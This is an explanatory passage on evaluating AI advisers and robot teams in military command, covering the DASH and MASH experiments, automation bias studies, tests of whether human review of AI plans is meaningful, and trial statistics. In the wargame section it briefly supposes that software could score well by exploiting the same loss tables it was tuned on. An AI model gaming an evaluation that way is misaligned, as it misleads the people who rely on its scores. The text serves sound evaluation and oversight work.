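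The proposal is still an outline, and Webb and Hunt give no figure for how much trust is enough. Researchers could calculate one from the penalties for mistakes if operators express their trust as a probability. If accepting a bad shortcut loses 10 points and rejecting a good one loses 1, operators should accept a shortcut only when the chance that it is good is above 10/11, or 91 percent. The penalties are reversed for the mine warnings, so a chance above 1/11, or 9 percent, is enough. An operator who thinks the software is right 80 percent of the time should therefore follow its mine warnings but check its shortcuts.

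Webb and Hunt want robots to estimate people's trust during a mission and respond when it falls. One sign of falling trust they list is more frequent overrides, which could prompt the robot to try to repair that trust. But an operator who takes over just before the robot drives into a bog is relying on it correctly. If the robot responded by reassuring the operator, it would encourage overreliance. Webb and Hunt also suggest simulating, after the mission, what would have happened if the team had acted differently. An evaluator could use these simulations to check which overrides prevented a failure before treating any override as a sign of too little trust.

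## Evaluating AI advice for command decisions

Evaluators can check a recommended shortcut by driving it, but they can't check a plan for crossing a defended river that way. They therefore score command decisions indirectly, by asking experts to grade the plan, comparing it with what a panel would have done, timing the staff, counting the options, or playing the plan out in a wargame. All of these measures can make poor advice look good.

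### Why command decisions are hard to score

Luck makes the result of a single battle weak evidence about the quality of the plan. Suppose a crossing at the southern ford would succeed 70 percent of the time and one at the northern ford 50 percent. If two brigades each try one ford, only the southern crossing succeeds in 35 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.5). Both succeed or both fail in half of the cases, and only the northern crossing succeeds in the remaining 15 percent. An evaluator would need about 90 attempts at each ford to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An army could not make that many crossings, and the enemy would adapt after the first few.

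The right choice also depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains that Australian doctrine defines the commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". A fast crossing with heavier losses may be right if the brigade has to hold the far bank by dawn, but a slower and safer one may be better if it has to fight again the next day. An evaluator can write the intent into the scenario so that everyone pursues the same aim, but the trial then can't show whether the software would serve a commander with other priorities.

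The most important decisions are rare, so an average score can hide failures in them. Suppose planning software gives good advice on all 98 routine resupply problems in a trial but bad advice on the only two river crossings, where a brigade is at stake. It still scores 98 percent. Evaluators should report results for these decisions separately and include more of them in the scenarios.

### Asking experts to grade the plan

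Experts can judge a plan by what the commander could have known, which keeps luck from affecting the score, but they often disagree. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement as part of a test of language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The models had to do mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what problem it faces before proposing a course of action.

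Each of the ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries and the commander's guidance, which were deliberately incomplete and partly contradictory. Because no single answer is correct, planning experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no requirements instead of model answers. One requirement is that the analysis bring out the tension between protecting Cuban civilians now and preparing for a regime change that nobody has authorised yet. An answer earns 2, 5 or 9 points for each requirement it meets, depending on the requirement's importance, and loses 5 or 9 for specific mistakes, such as treating an uncertain report as fact.

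The best of the 20 models got 62 percent of the items right. Overall, the models met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer was in a single document but only 33 percent of those they had to infer. About 60 percent of their failures were omissions, while less than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. They also made about four of the listed mistakes per analysis. Officers who rate AI-written plans can easily overlook what a fluent plan leaves out. A checklist written before the graders see any plan makes omissions easier to notice.

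Four planners with formal military education graded the same 190 items from ten analyses. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If graders pass half of all items, two of them will agree on 50 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 corresponds to agreement on 71 percent. The planners split two against two on 26 items. The items were narrow questions with written pass and fail conditions, so officers asked only whether a plan is viable will probably agree less. An evaluator therefore needs several graders working independently and should report how much they agreed.

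An AI model graded all the analyses because there were over a thousand, too many for experts to read. When most planners agreed on an item, the model matched them 78 percent of the time. Its average agreement with individual planners was 0.40, close to the 0.43 among the planners themselves. But on the most serious mistakes it matched the majority only 64 percent of the time, partly because graders found the scoring of mistakes confusing. An AI judge may therefore be adequate for ranking programs but unsafe for deciding whether a particular plan contains a disastrous error.

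Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written analyses for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. The score of 62 percent therefore doesn't show whether the best model is better or worse than a competent staff. The score also covers only a model working alone, although researchers could use the same requirements to grade a plan that a staff wrote with the model's help.

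### Agreement with a panel

An evaluator can have a panel of experts solve the same problem and count how often the commander or the software makes the panel's choice, instead of grading the plan itself. This is quick once the panel has finished, but it's unreasonable to expect full agreement. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared each of four expert planners with the majority of the other three, the average kappa was 0.52, so a pass mark well above that would fail the experts too.

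Members of a panel can also make the same mistake. If they all learned from the same doctrine, they may all choose the southern ford, and the enemy may expect them to. A commander who chose the northern ford to surprise the enemy would lose points for disagreeing with the panel. Evaluators can reduce this problem by showing the panel any unusual plan, with the reasons for it, and asking whether it is acceptable.

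### Time, options and wargames

Time to decide is easy to measure, and it matters because a good plan can come too late in war. But a short time doesn't show that the plan is good, and the time saved may be small compared with the whole process. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the US Air Force's planning framework, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). If the other 12 steps take 100 minutes, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one shortens the process from 119 minutes to 101, or by 15 percent. The measured time should also include a person's check of the plan, rather than end when the software displays it.

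Scoring software by the number of options it produces rewards near-copies. Ten plans that cross the same ford five minutes apart give the commander little choice. A better count includes only options that are workable and differ in an important way, such as the place, the main risk or the units involved. Even then, more options help only if someone has time to compare them and can tell the good ones from the bad.

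Wargames let an evaluator return to the same position and try another plan, which real war never allows. However, the result depends on the opponent and on the rules or umpires that decide who wins each engagement. A cautious opponent may let a reckless crossing succeed. If a developer tuned the planning software on the same loss tables that the wargame uses, the software may do well by exploiting the tables. One game, like one battle, provides little information, so the evaluator should play each plan many times against different opponents and report both the average result and the spread.

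### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force used several of these substitutes in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Companies and a team of military programmers had about two weeks to build AI tools, each for one kind of decision.

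| Experiment | Decision tested | People without AI | AI tools or people using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | What could be done about a unit or object, such as striking or refuelling it | Baseline for comparison | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Which weapon and aircraft to use against a target | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, not all of them workable |
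| DASH 3 | A complete course of action | About 19 minutes; 48 percent of plans viable and tactically valid | Up to 90 percent faster; 97 percent viable and valid for the best tools |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian personnel worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, as described in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. They had practised once by the second run, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. If half of the crews had started with the AI, the Air Force could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of practice. Officers reported that the tools made about as many errors as people did.

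DASH 2 shows that the number of options AI tools generate can be a poor guide to how many a commander can use. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to look through the options for one problem.

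Not all of the software's options were good. According to the release, the software was as accurate as people, but Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that some plans were not completely viable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude explained that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force calculated that a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90 percent. At 70 percent, ten plans would include seven valid ones on average, more than the three that people produced in total. But a commander who picked one of the ten without checking would have a 30 percent chance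 of picking an invalid one.

DASH 3, held in September 2025, produced the most striking figures. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that six industry teams and one Air Force team took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to other bases. People typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. Machines generated recommendations up to 90 percent faster, and the best machine solutions were 97 percent viable and valid.

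The reported speeds are not quite consistent. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves 1.9 minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, also said the AI systems generated plans in under a minute, a cut of about 95 percent or more. The two statements may refer to different tools or problems. By either figure, the AI systems were much faster, and nobody reported seeing them invent facts.

### What DASH 3 compared

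This compares the best machine solutions, at 97 percent, with people in general, at 48 percent. Henley gives no results for the other tools or for the best human crew. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results also inflates its score. If seven tools each had an 80 percent chance of producing a viable plan and each submitted 20 plans, the best score would average about 91 percent by chance. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or to test the winning tool again on new problems.

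The number of plans behind the percentages is also missing. If 12 of 25 plans produced by people had been viable, the true share could be anywhere from about 28 to 69 percent. Even 69 percent is well below 97 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could make the gap look much bigger or smaller than it is.

Henley doesn't name the judges or explain what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", and Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. If the judges could tell which plans came from software, their expectations may have affected the scores. The trained planners who graded the mission analyses often disagreed even with written criteria, so DASH 3 needed several judges who didn't know where each plan came from. A pass mark for viability also doesn't measure how good a plan is. A crew that tried bolder plans could produce the best one of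 the day and still score lower than a tool that got 97 percent with safe, mediocre plans.

The test conditions put the human operators at a disadvantage. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the Air Force deliberately took them outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems that involved several kinds of forces. Most were experienced in air operations, but one enlisted participant with two years' training had no experience with electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes a mix of junior and senior operators. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The 48 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do on familiar work, though wars also produce unfamiliar problems.

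People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Operators forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative text so that its software could use them. The minute the software needed doesn't include this human work. In a war, someone would have to repeat the work whenever the data changed, unless the company could automate it. Part of the software's advantage may have come from this preparation. Giving a crew the same cleaned-up data in a searchable table would help test that.

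The simulation did not fully model weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand, a method known as white carding. This gap is notable because weather had caused problems for a tool in DASH 2.

Most importantly, the headline figures compare people's plans with the software's and leave out the third part of the comparison described earlier, the plans people settled on after using the software. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". The published DASH results don't show this. Earlier research suggests that when the machine is much better than the person, as it appears to have been here, the team will usually do worse than the machine alone. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about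 80% solutions" and a good starting point. To find out whether operators improved them, judges would have to score each plan before and after the operator changed it.

DASH 3 is good evidence that software can draft workable plans very quickly from a well-prepared briefing. It doesn't show that commanders make better decisions with the software. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was fit for operational use.

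### MASH and the 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added any support the plan needed (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Different companies had built the tools, and Air Force Research Laboratory software passed data between them. Space Force members took part alongside airmen for the first time.

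Checking each step matters more when tools are linked, because errors accumulate. Suppose three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody catches those errors. The whole chain is then right only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A person who sees only the final plan may not notice that the first tool misidentified the target, so evaluators should save what each tool passed to the next.

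The published evidence from MASH consists mainly of impressions. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. But in that week the team had also practised and the developers had kept changing the tools. Frost reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of plans in the second week but gave no figures. The operators also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is an excellent way to improve software quickly, but people who helped shape a tool are not independent judges of it. Two months later, Ohlund said the data analysis was still going on and described only "initial trends", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

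Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH experiment, held in July 2026. This time software recorded how crews worked both in baseline runs and with the companies' tools. Comparing the two is necessary to find out whether the tools help people, but the Air Force has not published the figures. Ohlund wants future experiments to give operators ambiguous problems that have "no perfect answer". Such problems are more realistic but harder to score, so agreed criteria and independent judges will matter even more.

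### Do officers follow bad advice?

If the best software is right 97 percent of the time, the commander's main contribution may be to catch the other 3 percent. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, would make that less likely. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied this bias in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The tendency to follow wrong advice varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident.

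Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Each participant classified ten aircraft, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Some received no advice. For the others, the researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was human or AI, whether it had been thoroughly tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was correct. The table covers only trials with AI advice in the easier half of the task, where participants could see all the features they needed.

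| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated share who switched when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The rates of 9.0 and 3.9 percent understate the danger of following bad advice, because they include trials in which the advice was right. The next row is more useful because it comes from a statistical model that is limited to wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and accuracy in practice. By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did.

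Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Their counts don't support this well. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258, and the cadets failed to switch in 229 of those. If all 229 were refusals, the cadets would have rejected almost 90 percent of the correct advice. But they had classified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these trials they had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Relative AI reliance, the measure described earlier, would exclude those trials.

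Training is only one possible reason for the cadets' lower automation bias. The public sample identified just 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice accuracy only partly corrects for this. The public also answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

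The cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was still in training (4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. In this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, although caring about test results is sensible. If a supplier exaggerates how well it has tested its software, officers who pay attention to such claims may be misled more than those who don't.

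*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60 to 80 percent of recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. That is much higher than the cadets' 8 percent. Quoting any single rate of automation bias would be misleading, because the rate depends on how easily people can see the error, how much time they have and whether they commit to an answer first, as the cadets did.

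Officers can also reject correct advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Identifying aircraft is only slightly like making a command decision. It has a right answer that a person can check within seconds, and it doesn't require weighing casualties against time. The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It couldn't detect people who failed to act because the software didn't warn them. That may be the greater danger with AI plans whose main fault is leaving things out.

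### Is the human decision more than a formality?

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted DASH, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision. How much control this gives the human depends on what they do before approving a plan. Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to create the decision, from a human "on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and ranked all the recommendations. A commander on the loop may never see the options that the computer ranked low.

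Diplomats and lawyers often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but Hepworth and colleagues point out that they have not agreed on what it means. UN negotiators on autonomous weapons now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. An evaluator can still test whether a particular commander is exercising judgement by looking at how long the commander takes to review the AI's advice, whether the review catches errors, what it changes and whether the commander can explain the decision.

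A very short review time can prove that an officer skipped a check. Suppose an officer has to compare each proposed target with a map, the date of the intelligence and a list of protected sites, and an experienced colleague needs at least three minutes to do this. An officer who approves 60 targets in an hour can't have done it for most of them. A long review is much weaker evidence that the check happened, because the officer may have been interrupted. Comparing an officer's review times across different plans reveals more. If the officer spends 40 seconds on routine plans and also 40 seconds on plans with contradictory intelligence, the officer probably missed the contradiction.

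Disputes about real operations often depend on how long operators spent reviewing the AI's advice. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to assess targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably incorrect. Recorded review times would help settle such disputes if independent investigators could inspect them.

In a simulation, the evaluator can plant flawed plans among the software's recommendations and count how many the commander catches. This is the most direct test, and it is necessary when the software makes few errors of its own. Catching eight of ten planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 44 to 97 percent, so the evaluator should combine results from many commanders.

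The errors planted in test plans have to resemble the ones the software makes. A plan that sends tanks across deep water is too easy to catch and will make the reviewer look more skilled than they are. Better examples are a weapon that doesn't suit the weather, or a missing unit that was supposed to guard a ford. The commander should also review sound plans, because otherwise someone who rejects every plan would get a perfect score. People look harder when they expect errors, so an evaluator who plants an error in one of every five plans will probably overestimate how many the commander would catch if only one plan in 30 were flawed. Planting errors rarely, over several weeks of normal exercises, gives a more realistic result.

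The number of changes a commander makes to an AI's plans doesn't show how carefully the commander reviewed them. If a commander approves 200 plans in a row without changing any, the approval may be a formality, or the plans may have been good. A commander who knows that changes are being counted can also move a start time by five minutes to look engaged. Independent judges should compare the plans before and after the changes. If the changed plans are no better, the commander is adding work but not judgement. As with simpler advice, it also helps to ask some commanders for their own plan before they see the AI's.

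A commander who has thought about a plan should be able to explain why it is better than the main alternative, what could go wrong and what news would lead to a different choice. But software can supply fluent reasons for its own plans, and the commander may simply repeat them, so the evaluator should ask about something the software didn't mention. For a river crossing, the evaluator might ask what the commander would do if the bridging company arrived six hours late. A commander who understands the plan can say which parts depend on the bridge. The evaluator can also change one important fact in the scenario and see whether the decision changes.

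Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to require "narrative audits", written accounts of a commander's reasoning that others can examine. They also propose exercises in which officers challenge the software's recommendations, and procedures for working without it. These proposals are sensible, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat offer no evidence that the audits improve decisions. The audits may also favour commanders who write well, and an account written after the battle will reflect what the commander has learned since. Recording a few sentences before the order goes out avoids the second problem.

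An officer might pass all of these checks in a quiet exercise and still approve every AI recommendation during a busy night. The evaluator should repeat the checks at the pace and with the number of decisions expected in war.

### The case for speed and its critics

Advocates argue that the side that gathers information, decides and gives orders faster can act before its enemy is ready. They can point to large savings in staff and time. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that helps find and identify targets, with 20 people. The corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues also cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven brought information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Frost argues more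 modestly that the DASH tools let battle managers consider more options in the same time.

Critics answer that approving a decision at the end of a fast process may not amount to control. Witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue more broadly that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so officers who spend years approving software's plans may lose the ability to notice when a plan is wrong. They also fear that staffs that rely on similar AI models will all miss the same surprise. A two-week experiment can't test either claim, because that would require comparing officers over several years, including in exercises with the software switched off.

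Maven's savings are measures of performance, in the sense used earlier, and don't show how many of the targets were correct. The critics have to account for the fact that slow decisions also lead to deaths, and that people in DASH 3 produced more unworkable plans than workable ones. The two sides disagree partly about how the saved time is used, which an evaluator can measure.

Suppose a commander has an hour to make a decision and the staff needs 19 minutes to draft a plan, which leaves 41 minutes to examine it. If software drafts the plan in one minute, the commander has 59 minutes to examine it. But if headquarters responds by expecting three decisions an hour, each gets 20 minutes, which leaves 19 to examine the plan, less than half the time available before the software was introduced.

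## Choosing the measures and running the trial

An evaluator has to run a trial to find out how a headquarters uses the minutes that software saves, or how many robots a soldier can safely supervise. The first step is to write down the decision that the trial will inform, such as "Should the supply platoon start using the route adviser, with one operator for four robots?" From this question, the evaluator can work out which soldiers, robots and ground to test, and can see that the comparison is the way the platoon works now. "How good is the route adviser?" is too vague to settle these choices.

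The evaluator then chooses a few measures, decides where to test and with whom, runs the trial, and analyses the results following a plan written beforehand. Before the first run, the evaluator and the commander should agree on a result that would make the answer no, because the trial isn't worth its cost if no result could do that.

### Five criteria for choosing measures

Donmez and colleagues proposed five criteria for choosing measures. One of these is experimental constraints, meaning the limits set by time, money, the stage of development and the place of testing. Developers need controlled experiments to compare ideas for an early prototype, such as different levels of autonomy, but they need to test a finished system in conditions close to real use.

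Comprehensive understanding is how much a measure explains. Evaluators should start with measures that bear directly on the main question and add others only if they explain something new. If an evaluator already counts late deliveries, average delivery time adds little, but the operator's workload just before each delay may show why it happened. Donmez and colleagues suggest recording the conditions before an event as well as the response and the outcome. An operator who took 90 seconds to notice a stuck robot may have been inattentive, or two other robots may have needed attention at the time.

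A measure with good construct validity changes when the metric it is meant to capture changes, and it means the same thing for different people and on different days. It also doesn't respond to similar metrics, whereas skin conductance does.

Statistical efficiency is the chance of getting a clear answer from the data. It depends on how many measures the evaluator analyses, how often the relevant events occur, and how large a difference each measure shows between conditions. Measurement technique efficiency means collecting the data without disturbing the person or the task. A head-mounted eye tracker, for example, can be uncomfortable enough to change how an operator works.

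The criteria apply to the whole set of measures, because one measure can interfere with another. For example, freezing a simulation to ask questions makes response times from the same run hard to interpret.

### Scoring measures by benefit and cost

Donmez and Cummings, in *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, turned the criteria into a calculation. The evaluator gives each criterion a weight for its importance and each measure a score for how well it meets the criterion:

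benefit = Σ (weight of benefit criterion × score of the measure)

cost = Σ (weight of cost criterion × score of the measure)

The evaluator ranks the measures by their weighted benefits minus their weighted drawbacks, with the highest total first. Suppose validity has a weight of 0.9, unobtrusiveness 0.5 and analysis time, which is a drawback, 0.6. A workload questionnaire scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 on these, for a total of 0.54 + 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.82. An eye tracker scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, for a total of 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.48 = 0.12.

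Donmez and Cummings tested two ways of weighting the criteria with 31 human factors practitioners, who had to choose workload measures for an imaginary drone experiment. The practitioners compared the criteria in pairs in one method and dragged each criterion onto a ten-slot scale in the other. Comparing pairs took 73 percent longer, and the software often rejected the answers as inconsistent. For the 15 people who had to pick a single measure, the pairs method recommended the one they had already chosen in 73 percent of cases, and the scale did so in 87 percent. Donmez and Cummings concluded that neither method brought a substantial benefit.

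This is not surprising, since the practitioners supplied nearly all the formula's numbers. The formula itself is also flawed. Listing more benefits than costs raises every total, and two nearly identical questionnaires each get full credit although the second adds almost nothing. The list of criteria was more useful than the arithmetic. The practitioners rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5, and some of them needed the reminder. Of the 16 who could choose several measures, six were wrong about how extra measures affect false findings, and five of those six thought that fewer measures would produce more false findings.

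### What else can change the results

When two designs get different results in a trial, the cause may be something other than the designs. Steinfeld and colleagues list many such influences, from the radio link to the operator's motivation. The table adds ways to deal with them.

| Influence | How it can distort a result | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Operators steer and plan worse when the picture lags | Use the same link in every condition and log the delay |
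| Jitter, or variation in the delay | Operators can't get used to a lag that keeps changing | Report the spread of delays as well as the average |
| Limited bandwidth | Compression removes detail from the video | Test at the picture quality soldiers will have in use |
| Robot lag | Time the robot spends computing looks like time the operator spends thinking | Log when a command arrives and when the robot acts on it |
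| Slow display updates | The operator reacts late because the screen is out of date | Log when information reaches the screen |
| Training | The design people know better, or use second, looks better | Train everyone to the same standard and vary the order |
| Motivation | Bored participants make a good design look poor | Give all groups the same instructions and rewards |
| Stress, fatigue, light and weather | One design gets the easier conditions | Spread the designs evenly over days and hours, and record conditions |

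Evaluators can easily mistake a robot's lag for a problem with its display. Suppose operators take 10 seconds to reroute a robot with either of two displays. With the old display, the robot starts moving 1 second after the command, but with the new one it first spends 4 seconds calculating a safer path. An evaluator who times everything from the start of the operator's task until the robot moves gets 11 and 14 seconds, and may conclude that the new display confuses people. Steinfeld and colleagues advise special care with prototypes because the robots' behaviour varies.

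Holding an influence constant makes a comparison fair but limits the conditions the result applies to. If every run has a perfect radio link, the trial can't show which display is better when the link is bad. If soldiers will often encounter an influence, the evaluator should vary it on purpose, for instance by adding half a second of delay to half of the runs with each display. The evaluator should also record influences that nobody can control, such as rain, so that the analysis can allow for them.

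### Simulator or field

In a simulator, an evaluator can make a robot fail at a chosen moment, repeat the same mission for every soldier and expose nobody to danger. Donmez and colleagues therefore recommend simulators for studying responses to rare events. But simulators are artificial, and only field tests show how a system performs in actual use. Observers who watch soldiers at work are more valuable in field tests than in simulators.

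The simulator also has to accurately model the conditions the trial depends on. If its mud never traps a robot, operators will learn to trust routes through mud. An evaluator can check this by driving real robots along some of the same routes and comparing how often the real and simulated robots get stuck.

Even an accurate simulator may change how people work. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by the US Army, compared how people did the same job in real buildings and in a copy of them on a screen. Each participant guarded two computer servers in different buildings with the help of two patrolling robots, which sent video and raised an alert when they saw an intruder. An intruder needed 30 seconds to hack a server, and the participant could stop this by coming within a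 metre. The servers also heated up. Participants could cool a server from a monitoring room until it reached 80°C, but after that they had to go to it in person.

The analysis covered 28 people, 14 in each version, who completed three 15-minute trials. Dallas and colleagues matched the building plans, the robots' patrols and each person's walking speed. They measured how long servers stayed hacked or overheated, gave people a trust questionnaire and the NASA-TLX, and asked them questions during pauses.

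Performance, trust and awareness did not differ significantly between the real and virtual versions. In the last trial, the average workload score was 70 out of 100 in the real buildings and 58 on the screen. People in the real buildings reported more physical demand, while those at the screen reported more mental demand. Most people in the real buildings stayed in the monitoring room and went out when needed, while more of those at the screen patrolled and tried to predict where the next intruder would appear. Some complained that their virtual selves walked too slowly, although they moved at the participants' own walking speed.

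The experiment by Dallas and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that virtual trials are a good substitute for estimating performance and general human factors. With 14 people in each group, it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed real differences in performance or trust. The overall workload difference is also uncertain. It was barely significant in the last trial (p = 0.046), where it was one of a dozen comparisons, and it was not significant over all three trials. The evidence for a difference in physical demand is much stronger, but that result was predictable because walking between buildings is more tiring than pressing keys.

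The difference in strategy matters most for a military trial, though the researchers inferred it from interviews and recordings while knowing which version each person had used. If operators patrol in the simulator but wait at a control post in the field, the simulator results may lead a designer to improve the wrong display. Evaluators should therefore compare how people work in the two settings as well as how well they perform.

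### False findings and missed failures

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would have less than a 5 percent probability of producing one at least as large. A device that has no effect therefore has a 5 percent chance of appearing to make a difference on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Measures of the same people are rarely independent, so the true figure is usually lower, but still far above 5 percent.

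The simplest remedy is to name one main measure before the trial and use the others to help explain the result or suggest ideas to test later. If all 20 must count equally, the evaluator can set a significance threshold of 0.25 percent for each (5 divided by 20), but this makes real differences harder to detect. Donmez and colleagues prefer leaving out measures that nobody expects to differ.

Rare failures cause the opposite mistake, in which a dangerous system looks safe. Suppose an operator receives 30 prompts that a robot has failed and responds to all of them. If the true miss rate were 10 percent, a perfect score would still occur about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). At the usual 95 percent confidence, 30 prompts without a miss show only that the rate is below about 9.5 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so showing a rate below 1 percent takes about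 300 prompts without a miss, or about 475 if the operator misses one.

Strict safety targets therefore require a lot of testing. If robots fail once in every 20 hours of supervision, 300 natural failures would take 6,000 hours, so the evaluator has to stage most of them in a simulator. A good team can also fail the test by chance. An operator who misses 0.5 percent of prompts has a 22 percent chance of answering 300 in a row.

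Ten soldiers who each answer 30 prompts provide less evidence than 300 unrelated prompts would, because some soldiers are more attentive than others. If answers from the same soldier correlate at 0.1, the 300 prompts provide as much evidence as about 77 independent ones. A perfect score then shows that the miss rate is below about 4 percent, rather than below 1 percent. Adding soldiers helps more than giving the same soldiers more prompts.

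### Few soldiers and changing software

Trained operators are scarce. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two designs, an evaluator needs about 64 soldiers per design if each soldier uses only one. If every soldier uses both designs and the two scores correlate at 0.7, about 21 soldiers in total are enough, because comparing each soldier's two scores removes most of the difference between strong and weak operators.

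Donmez and colleagues suggest other ways to get more from a small group, such as using more sensitive measures, comparing extreme conditions instead of moderate ones, or testing only experienced people. The last two make the results harder to generalize, since a display that helps veterans working with ten robots may not help recruits working with four.

The evaluator should also decide beforehand which runs to leave out. Dallas and colleagues recruited 33 people but excluded three because of technical faults and two for not following instructions. That was reasonable in a study of human behaviour, but a test of a military system should include the runs in which the software crashed, because leaving them out would make the system look better than it is.

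Software often changes after the trial, but the trial tested only the version that soldiers used. An update that makes an adviser more accurate can still cause accidents, because operators have learned where the old version made mistakes and will check the wrong routes. Repeating the whole trial after every update would be impractical, so the evaluator can keep a fixed set of several hundred route problems and run each new version on them without people. If the recommendations, display and alerts hardly change, the old results with soldiers probably still apply. If the new version starts recommending routes through mud, a smaller trial with soldiers should concentrate on muddy routes. The evaluator should keep some problems secret from the developer, who could otherwise tune the software to them.

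### What official guidance requires

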